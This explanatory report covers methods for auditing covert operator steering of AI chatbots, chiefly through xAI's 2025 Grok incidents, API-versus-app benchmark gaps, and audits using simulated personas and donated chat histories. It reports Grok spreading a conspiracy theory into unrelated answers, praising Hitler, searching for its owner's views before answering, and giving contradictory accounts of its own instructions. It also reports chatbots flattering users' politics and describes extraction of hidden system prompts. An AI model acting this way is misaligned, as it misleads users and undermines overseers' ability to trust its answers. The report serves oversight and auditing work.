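Auditors can reduce this problem by saving the prompt on the day they collect the answers, along with the account settings and whether search was on. For Claude, Willison maintains a dated archive of the published prompts, with a daily check of Anthropic's pages for new versions. An archive like this can't include versions that the operator never published.

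## The Grok incidents of 2025

Four times in 2025, users noticed Grok behaving strangely and xAI then gave an explanation. Outsiders can rarely compare their guesses with an operator's account, but in these cases they could, and sometimes they could also compare both with a system prompt. Grok was also unusually easy to watch, because users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, can tag Grok's account with a question and anyone can read the reply.

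### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

On the weekend of 22 February, users turned on a setting that displays Grok 3's reasoning and asked it who was the biggest spreader of misinformation. According to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025), the reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. TechCrunch reproduced the behavior once. By Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again.

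Users also found the instruction, and one of them, quoted by the Latin Times, posted the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" and said it came from the part of the prompt about search results. Unlike the instruction in Grok's reasoning, this one excludes sources from the search results but doesn't restrict whom the model can name. The displayed reasoning was a good lead, but an auditor who took it literally would have misdescribed how the steering worked.

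Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction within a day. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users complained. The users had therefore been right about the instruction and its location. The account of who wanted it and whether anyone approved it rests on Babuschkin's word.

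Babuschkin also presented the episode as a success for openness, writing that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". According to Willison, that post had disappeared by July. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this instruction only stopped Grok from quoting the prompt by accident.

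In April the same Decoder article reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump when asked the misinformation question. They now replied that the biggest source was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The reporter took this consistency as a sign that the models had been changed intentionally. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI said the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for more openness about other ways of controlling the answers, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

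The two models changed together, which suggests a shared cause, such as the search system or a filter, though xAI could also have retrained both. The Decoder gives no count of the answers before and after the change, and no leaked instruction or admission established the cause. The April change may have been undisclosed steering or an ordinary update that made Grok more cautious about everyone.

### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

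For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. CNBC got similar replies when it questioned Grok.

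Users could see from a handful of replies, without a statistical test, that something was wrong, because an assistant normally has no reason to bring up South African farmers in an answer about baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have been on topic, and many readers would have taken them for the model's ordinary view. Auditors can include questions far from the suspected subject, as these users did by accident.

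Finding the cause was harder, and Grok's own answers about it were contradictory. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok told some users its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, Grok said no.

Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to produce what it called its verbatim system prompt. The text included instructions to accept "white genocide" as real and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". This fits the replies very well, but Tufekci warned that Grok might have invented the text. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* describes a rival theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Fraser suspected that xAI had given the instruction to a separate program,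 hidden from users, that searched the web and X and passed Grok a "Post Analysis". Grok's own system prompt would then contain nothing incriminating. Both theories predict the same off-topic replies, so asking more questions about baseball could not have shown which was right.

Many of Grok's original replies had been deleted by the time Landymore wrote, and he could not verify every screenshot that remained.

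xAI's statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes, came on 16 May. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. This supports Tufekci's theory over Fraser's, although a loose reading of "the Grok response bot's prompt" could include instructions to a helper program.

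*Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* notes that xAI's statement left out the text of the modification and the name of the person who made it. Tufekci's version is therefore still unconfirmed. xAI said the person had got around its review process but, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, did not explain how one person could get such access without anyone noticing. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

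"Unauthorised" is xAI's description. It may well be true, since a company trying to spread a claim quietly would be unlikely to want it in answers about baseball. But an approved, untested instruction would also be likely to misfire this way, and only xAI has the records that could show which happened. Later accounts often omit the attribution to xAI. The Future of Life Institute simply describes February and May as two incidents of unauthorised changes. Neumann and colleagues even use the word for the hate speech of July, which xAI blamed on its own update.

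The prompts xAI published didn't show what had happened in May, because they were the repaired version. heise online found mainly technical instructions in them and no evidence of influence on content. That reading seems too kind, because *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that they described Grok as "extremely skeptical", and such an instruction can affect what a model says about history. On 15 May, a day after the first off-topic replies, Grok had questioned whether six million Jews died in the Holocaust and said that political motives might have distorted the number. xAI attributed this to the unauthorised change as well. The standing instruction to be skeptical might also have caused it, and an outsider cannot tell which did without the text of the modification.

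### July: the antisemitic posts

By July, outsiders had an official prompt to consult, and it led some of them to the wrong explanation.

Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to PolitiFact, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt over the same weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new instructions. Later that day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

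Simon Willison's "best guess" on 10 July was that those two lines were the root of the problem (in a post collected in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). They seemed an obvious explanation because they were public and their date and theme matched the incident.

xAI gave a different account two days later. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blames an update containing "deprecated code", which made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that, by xAI's account, an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and made Grok mirror the tone and context of the posts around it. The lines that xAI now quoted, including the one about not being afraid to offend, had never appeared in its public repository. Willison added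 a correction to his post.

xAI's own edits suggest that it was unsure at first. It deleted the published line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July, the day after the worst posts, and on 12 July it restored a similar one. A company that still blamed that line would probably have left it out. This is weak evidence, but it comes from dated changes to a public file, which are harder to adjust afterwards than a press statement.

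Even so, the published lines did some harm. In its test with dated prompts, The New York Times found that the July instructions moved many of Grok's political answers to the right. The published lines may also have made the hidden ones more dangerous. xAI insisted that the fault lay in the prompt and not in the underlying model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, reasonably objected that other companies' models can't be pushed into Nazism with a small change to the prompt. If he is right, the prompt triggered behavior that training should have prevented.

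### July: searching for Musk's opinion

Grok 4 appeared the same week, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes using a paid account to ask the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed steps included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel".

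Others saw the same pattern. Data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question on the conflict were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. The behaviour also varied between runs. In one reported case, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

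Willison found no instruction to follow Musk when he asked Grok 4 for its system prompt, which it repeated readily. For controversial questions, the prompt directed the model to search for sources representing all parties. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions, which he also extracted, mentioned Musk.

When Willison then asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, ignored the request for a single word, and produced a table of arguments on both sides. He concluded that Grok had searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. One run of each wording is very little evidence, given how much Grok's answers varied, but his guess explained why Grok searched for Musk's views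 even though no instruction to do so had been found.

On 15 July xAI gave almost the same explanation. It said that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then, to align itself with the company, searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI could have read Willison's post, which was four days old, so the agreement is not fully independent. xAI added an instruction to the prompt to base answers on independent analysis. A comment in the published prompt said that relying on Musk's statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

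That comment attributes the habit to the model rather than to its prompt. The origin of the habit is unknown. It could have emerged unintentionally, or training could have rewarded answers that agreed with the company. xAI had not released a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and evaluation.

### Whether the repository kept up

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's repository contained prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot on X and X's "Explain" feature, along with text that xAI places before requests to its API. The institute said that xAI regularly released the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products, which overstated xAI's disclosure, given the missing lines in July. The institute's list also omits the chatbot personas whose instructions Grok's website had exposed in August, a leak recorded in the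 OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025).

The updates then seem to have stopped. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository was last updated on 18 November 2025, though the company had updated three other repositories on 10 September 2026. The last prompt update came before the release of Grok 4.6, which was on 12 August 2026 according to AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* (2026), a commercial guide.

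xAI's prompt repository almost certainly no longer matches the product. The company edited one Grok prompt three times in a single week of July 2025, so it is very unlikely to be running the new model on instructions it wrote nine months earlier. The mismatch could be due to neglect rather than concealment. Auditors who want a recent prompt have to rely on outside collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which has one for Grok 4.2, and check the copies themselves.

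### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The way people found these incidents makes them a poor guide to steering in general. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 169,137 public questions to Grok on X with their replies, and found that 76.8% of users had asked only one question and 1.46% had asked five or more. Someone who asks once has no earlier answer to compare with. Users could see the pattern in May because they could read Grok's replies to strangers, which people who use an assistant in private chats cannot do.

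The February instruction and the July searches were discovered because Grok displayed some of its working. The replies about South Africa stood out because they were off topic, and the praise for Hitler because it was shocking. No one had to measure a small lean to notice these incidents, but detecting the slower shift of Grok's political answers to the right did require measurement, which the New York Times test provided.

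A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose operators steer their assistants in 20 cases, 5 crude and 15 subtle, and the public notices 80% of the crude cases and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, the public will know of 4 crude cases and 1.5 subtle ones, so crude cases will make up about 73% of the known cases but only 25% of all cases.

Some assistants also get more public scrutiny than others. Musk is famous and politically divisive, so many people were looking for signs of his influence on Grok. Few would check whether a little-known company's assistant favoured one payroll service.

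The number of known incidents is a poor way to rank operators. Users caught the February instruction quickly partly because xAI let them see Grok's prompt. An operator that hid its prompts and its model's reasoning could steer its assistant more often and still have fewer known incidents.

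## Comparing the API with the consumer app

People noticed most of the Grok incidents because an answer looked odd. To find steering that produces normal-looking answers, an auditor needs a second set of answers for comparison. An obvious source is the same model accessed through the developer's API, which leaves out most of what the consumer app adds.

In 2024 a reporter at the news site Proof News asked Anthropic's Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Claude answered through the API that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while Anthropic's consumer chatbot firmly rejected the idea. The reporter saw similar differences on other simple questions, such as whether electric or petrol cars are better for the environment. But the reporter typed in only a few questions by hand, so we can't tell how common such differences are, and some may have been ordinary variation between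 repeated tries.

### Holding everything else still

By 2026 researchers had turned the comparison into a controlled experiment. In the most careful version, a Stanford study, Wang and colleagues first used the companies' documentation to pair each model name shown in an app with the nearest name in the API. For instance, they paired GPT 5.3 Instant in ChatGPT with the API model gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Companies don't generally reveal which exact version answers in the app, so a match could be wrong, and the later steps, however carefully done, would not expose the mistake.

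The next step is to send the same words to the API and the app at the same time. The Stanford software opened a new chat in every app, typed in the question, waited until all the app and API sessions were ready, and then submitted everything within seconds. Timing matters because companies change models without renaming them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared its own API tests of ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with an existing benchmark's results from August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as feeding a user's delusions, as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour was more common. An auditor who compared an August API test with an October app test would have mistaken that change for a difference between the API and the app.

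To prevent carryover from earlier use, Wang and colleagues also gave each run a new browser profile and turned off memory and chat history. They turned off tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini offered no way to turn search off, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the app and the API, with a request not to use it. Retrieval and account memory are two of the layers through which an operator might steer, so an experiment that switches them off cannot detect steering there.

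The researchers asked every question five times through the API and five times in the app, stripped the app's formatting from the answers, and graded them all with the same software. One of the researchers checked 1,280 of the software's decisions, mostly on answers it had marked wrong, and agreed with 98.7% of them. The paper is not entirely consistent about its use of fresh chats, because an appendix says the 200 social-bias questions were asked one after another in a single session. When the team reran those questions on two models, sending each one as a separate request, the scores changed by less than a point.

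### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

The experiment tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of the nine benchmarks (sets of test questions with known answers) cover general knowledge and reasoning. The other three test for social stereotypes, knowledge of expert-level facts, and sycophancy (the tendency to side with the user).

Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse overall in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, though not always in the same direction. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on the stereotype test in the app and 91.5% through the API.

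The sycophancy benchmark had the largest gap. It uses 100 pairs of posts from people asking whether they behaved badly. In one post of each pair the writer is in the right, and the other reverses the roles. A model fails the pair if it sides with the writer both times. The systems passed 79.1% of pairs through the API and 67.2% in the app, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% and 44.2%. The average gap over the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points.

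The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. The worst case was GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense sentence completion, where it scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. That gap varied across the five runs far more than randomness in individual answers would produce. Something in the app may have changed between runs, such as which model answered.

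The systems' rankings on the API only partly matched their rankings on the app. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two put the seven systems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was close to zero on two benchmarks where all the systems scored within a few points of one another, so small shifts changed their order. On the expert-level facts, where API scores ran from 14% to 63%, it was 0.96.

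Wang and colleagues compare the gap between ChatGPT's API and its app to the effect of going back a full model version. This comparison is shaky because the newer of the two models scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks. None of the benchmarks has questions about political parties or products, so the study doesn't measure political or commercial slant. It does show that an auditor who tests only the API can't assume the result holds in the app.

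### Adding a circulated system prompt

The app's hidden system prompt, which the API usually lacks, could explain why their scores differ. Wang and colleagues tested this on five of the systems by adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' prompts to the API requests. If the prompts caused the gap, the API scores should have moved towards the app scores.

The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. But with the prompts added, run-to-run agreement through the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

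Individual results show why the average hardly moved:

| System and benchmark | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, sentence completion | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

In the first row, the prompt moves the API's score about 2 points past the app's, and in the second, about 11 points past it. In the last two rows, it moves the API's score away from the app's. For Gemini, the average gap over the nine benchmarks fell from about 4.6 points to 2.5, while for GPT 5.3 Instant it grew from 3.9 to 7.1. The individual gaps listed in the paper average 3.8 points across all five systems without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The published figures of 6.5 and 6.4 must come from a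 different calculation, but the prompts don't close the gap under either calculation.

So the test doesn't rule out the hidden prompts as a source of the difference between the app and the API. A prompt can move a score by 25 points, and the circulated copies may not match the real prompts. An app's prompt may also refer to tools that the API request lacked. The similar consistency doesn't show that the copies were accurate either, because any long preamble might make a model's answers less consistent. Researchers could test this by running a prompt of the same length on an unrelated subject.

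Changing the API's other settings affected the scores far less. Varying randomness did not significantly change accuracy in any of eight tests, and varying the amount of reasoning changed it significantly in only one of eight.

### Refusals and cautious answers

Measuring refusals and evasions is a more direct way to look for steering than measuring accuracy, because an operator that wanted to keep a subject out of its product could have the assistant avoid it.

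Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested Gemini and ChatGPT with 100 sensitive statements and questions in October 2025. Twenty each concerned religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender, and the last twenty covered subjects such as violence and drugs. Judges compared the API's and the app's answers side by side and decided which was more moderated, or whether the two were alike. Two of the researchers judged together, and two models did the same task separately. The table gives the number of statements out of 100 for which each judge found a difference.

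| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The data are too weak to support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the apps are consistently stricter. The study has only one answer per statement from each side, so ordinary variation between runs could account for many of the differences. The paper's headline figures, which are GPT-4o's, show splits of 18 to 9 for Gemini and 18 to 13 for ChatGPT. If the app and the API were equally strict, splits at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time for Gemini and about 47% of the time for ChatGPT.

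Claude's verdicts are too lopsided to be due to chance, but they may reflect Claude's idea of moderation more than the apps' behaviour. On ChatGPT's answers, Claude agreed with the researchers in only 14% of cases. Cohen's kappa for judgements of moderation ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, where 0 means that judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long in the app, which left more room for caveats that a judge might count as moderation. A separate classifier that scored each answer individually reversed the result for Gemini, marking 89% of the API's answers as moderated and 78% of the app's.

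The API and the apps also received slightly different input. The researchers added a line to every request telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. They sent this line as a system prompt through the API, but typed it at the start of the message in the apps, which don't let users replace the system prompt. Models may give the two positions different weight, so this difference in placement could have caused part of the gap.

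A much larger study found a clearer difference. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 questions to five chatbots, 100 times each through the app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 answers. A judge model decided whether each answer addressed the question directly, and it matched human reviewers on 96.3% of a sample of 300. Through the API, 77.4% of answers were direct, against 62.2% in the apps. The gap was widest on questions that clinicians had rated high-risk (80.1% against 48.4%) and almost disappeared on those rated very low-risk.

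Gemini was the exception, answering directly slightly more often in the app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%). The gap between app and API could also vary by question within a single chatbot. ChatGPT was somewhat less direct in the app overall, but it answered one of the most dangerous questions directly 25 times out of 100 in the app and once through the API.

When someone reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly every time through the API and never in the app. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can itself do harm, so the app's less direct answers weren't necessarily safer.

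Their matching was looser than the Stanford team's. They reached ChatGPT and Grok through Microsoft's cloud service, and Claude and Llama through Amazon's, instead of through the developers' own APIs. They compared some of the Claude answers from Amazon with answers from Anthropic's API to check that Amazon had added no filtering, but that comparison doesn't show whether Microsoft had added any.

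### Long conversations

Testing with single questions misses behaviour that builds up over a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, play a trusting user with manic, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. Kimi K2 held 14 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o through the API, another 14 in the app, and the same number with ChatGPT-5. For the app, research assistants copied the messages by hand. Two research assistants scored each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

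ChatGPT-4o did much worse through the API, with an average harm score of 12.7 per turn against 7.4 in the app. Its score for referring the user to help was about 40 times as high in the app as through the API. ChatGPT-5 did better through the API, with a harm score of 1.95 against 2.26 in the app and a helpful score of 5.05 against 3.22.

The reversal is less certain than the result for ChatGPT-4o, because the difference of 0.31 between ChatGPT-5's two harm scores is smaller than either score's standard error. But ChatGPT-5 clearly didn't repeat the earlier pattern. An auditor who lowered ChatGPT-5's API score because the API had exaggerated harm for ChatGPT-4o would have made the app look safer than it was.

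The models in this study were unusually well matched, at least according to OpenAI's documentation, which described the API version of ChatGPT-5 as the one currently used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues say the two could still differ in several ways, including extra training, system prompts, tools and filters. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model, but the researchers saw no indication that the API did the same. This could explain why the app referred users to sources of help more often, though outsiders can't confirm it.

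The design is limited because only the opening message is identical. After that, the simulated user replies to whatever the assistant writes, so one early difference can send two conversations in different directions. With 14 conversations on each side, a few that went badly could noticeably change an average.

### When the operator disputes the test

Operators can answer an unflattering API result by saying that the public doesn't use the API. In January 2024, about 50 experts, including election officials, put voters' questions to five models through their APIs and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta responded that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers". The organisers replied in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that publicly available chatbots, including Perplexity Labs and Poe, used Llama 2. But a journalist who watched the test cautioned in AP's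 *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* that querying the APIs was not exactly how people use chatbots. The objection had merit, because Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs.

The same argument came up again before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on tests of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October, 13.9% of all answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date, as were one in three of Claude's. When asked about voting in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, which could have led voters to register too late.

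Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the work through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal study.

The result could be wrong for the reason Anthropic gives, but that doesn't show that Claude's app did any better. The testers replied with the right kind of evidence, an internal study, but NPR gives no figures for it, and "comparable" could cover a sizeable difference. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing an error rate of one in three from one in five takes about 170 different questions each for the API and the app. Either party could resolve this by publishing a matched run of that size, which would be easier for Anthropic because it can see which safeguards were on. The same objection applies to audits of shopping advice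 and candidate recommendations if they use only the API.

### From a gap to its cause

A well-measured gap proves that app users and API users get different treatment, but it doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues could rule out the wording of the question, the chat history and the tools because they had kept these the same. They could also test approximate system prompts and the randomness settings. They couldn't see which exact model version had answered, how the company had routed the request, or whether a filter had altered the answer before it reached the screen.

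Cantor and colleagues became more cautious on this point between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* (2026), they set out to determine whether safe behaviour was intrinsic to the model or depended on safeguards in the app. In the published version, they ask only whether the responses differ, although in the discussion they still attribute much of the safe behaviour to the apps' safeguards.

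It is even harder to establish why the app and the API differ. Lipphardt and colleagues write that the companies apply different moderation policies to the two, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell a deliberate policy from a technical constraint. The app would refuse more than the API whether its filter was meant to protect suicidal users or to suppress criticism of the operator's owner.

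Finding no gap between the app and the API doesn't prove neutrality either. If a developer trained its model to favour one party, both would share that bias and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The API can also include added instructions; xAI, for example, places its own text before API requests.

An auditor can make the comparison more informative by asking about two parties instead of one. If each term below is a refusal rate for questions about party A or party B, the product's extra slant is

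(app A − app B) − (API A − API B)

Suppose the API refuses 10% of questions about each party and the app refuses 25% about each. The app is more cautious but treats the parties alike, so the gap between them is zero. If the app instead refuses 25% of questions about party A and 11% about party B, the gap is 14 percentage points, and general caution can't explain it. The operator might have ordered that difference, or a filter might be reacting to a word like "fraud" that appears more often in questions about party A.

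## Audits through real users' accounts

In their benchmark study, Wang and colleagues turned memory off to compare the API and the app fairly. This also removed any steering that depends on stored information about the user. Suppose an operator instructs its assistant to praise one Senate candidate, but only to users who seem undecided from their past chats. An auditor with a new account has no past chats, so the instruction never takes effect.

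A new account isn't a neutral user either. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used an API to ask six models multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic respondents 70–77% of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the range fell to 14–43%. The same opening with "progressive Democrat" raised it to 85–93%. Saying that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI barely changed the answers, perhaps because the models were already answering as if to a researcher. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

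The "conservative Republican" opening may also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Under either explanation, an auditor who uses one blank account has measured only what one kind of user gets.

### Invented users

The simplest remedy is to create accounts for fictional users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened three new ChatGPT accounts and tried to give two of them political memories. They typed statements such as "I support DEI programs" up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored nothing. Discussing issues worked better, but inconsistently. ChatGPT stored the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight prompts, but nothing about gun rights after 11 prompts from the Republican persona.

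The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic one. Each persona had only one account, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Software can simulate users on a larger scale. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had language models pose as people with various political views and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The personas never stated their ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different personas.

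An invented profile can also reveal a slant that involves no false statement. Before a primary in Alaska, researchers at MIT asked Claude where "Dan Sullivan" stood on health care. Two Senate candidates had that name, but Claude discussed only the sitting Republican senator. 24-ore's *Zgjedhësit po përdorin ChatGPT për informacion mbi zgjedhjet*, an Albanian summary of a New York Times report, says that Claude told a Democratic profile that the senator had recently shown some flexibility and a Republican profile that he was broadly in line with his party's priorities, which could both be true. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the researchers said it was too early for definite conclusions about systematic bias.

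Invented accounts need no volunteers and expose nobody's private chats, though opening accounts for fictional people may break an operator's terms of service. Their main weakness is that they are less realistic than real users' accounts. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several ways of signalling a user's identity to a model and treats real conversation histories as the most realistic.

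In tests with recorded conversations, a user's identity can have very little effect on a model's answers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) placed recorded conversations ahead of sets of 50 questions on which people might seek important advice. Even between the most different groups of users, the models answered at most two of the 50 questions differently on average, and political leaning was among the traits that mattered least. Whether there was any earlier conversation at all made a much larger difference. An auditor who finds that memory changes an answer therefore can't assume that the user's politics caused the change.

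### Donated conversations

Auditors can also ask real users for their chat histories. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and collected 825,000 exchanges. Participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days and could earn up to $12. The sample therefore consists of heavy users. In addition, 61% are men and only four people are 65 or older.

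Most of these people didn't know when they wrote their chats that researchers would read them, so the study probably didn't change what they wrote. The histories also cover years, so they can reveal changes that a one-off test could not. For example, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

But a donated answer about the minimum wage can't show whether memory changed the slant, because auditors don't have the answer ChatGPT would have given the same person without memory.

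Donations are more useful for learning what the operator's software stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which draws on the same donated data, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a user request. About 28% contained information that the GDPR classes as sensitive, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

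Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. Garimella warns in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that memories can contain enough detail to identify a user, and found a spouse's name and a child's age in a personal list. A donor who consents to sharing such a list also reveals information about a spouse and child who have not consented. Karnam and colleagues left out the file of profile details, obtained ethics approval, and promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end.

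### Questions asked in volunteers' accounts

Auditors who want to choose the questions can ask users to enter them into their own assistants. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste in 13 prompts and copy back the answers. Pilot tests had shown that people dropped out of longer surveys. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's responses to a request for five company recommendations, but in only 35% of the responses from participants' accounts.

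That gap can't be attributed to memory alone, because the app also has its own system prompt and tools. The researchers could have isolated the effect of memory by asking each volunteer to repeat the prompts with it turned off. They also tried three kinds of simulated user, and those based on a written profile tended to get even more varied recommendations than the real people did. Simulated users can therefore get answers as varied as real users do without getting the same answers.

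A browser extension can do the pasting automatically, which makes repeated questions practical. It also requires more trust, since the volunteer is letting research software use a private account. Automated questions may break the operator's terms of service, which could cost the volunteer the account. The questions could also enter the volunteer's chat history and affect later answers unless the extension deletes them.

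### The Princeton audit

Princeton researchers used such an extension just before the US midterm elections, from 31 October to 3 November 2026. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. The extension then asked ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and software removed further sensitive details.

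The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order, without labels showing which had used memory.

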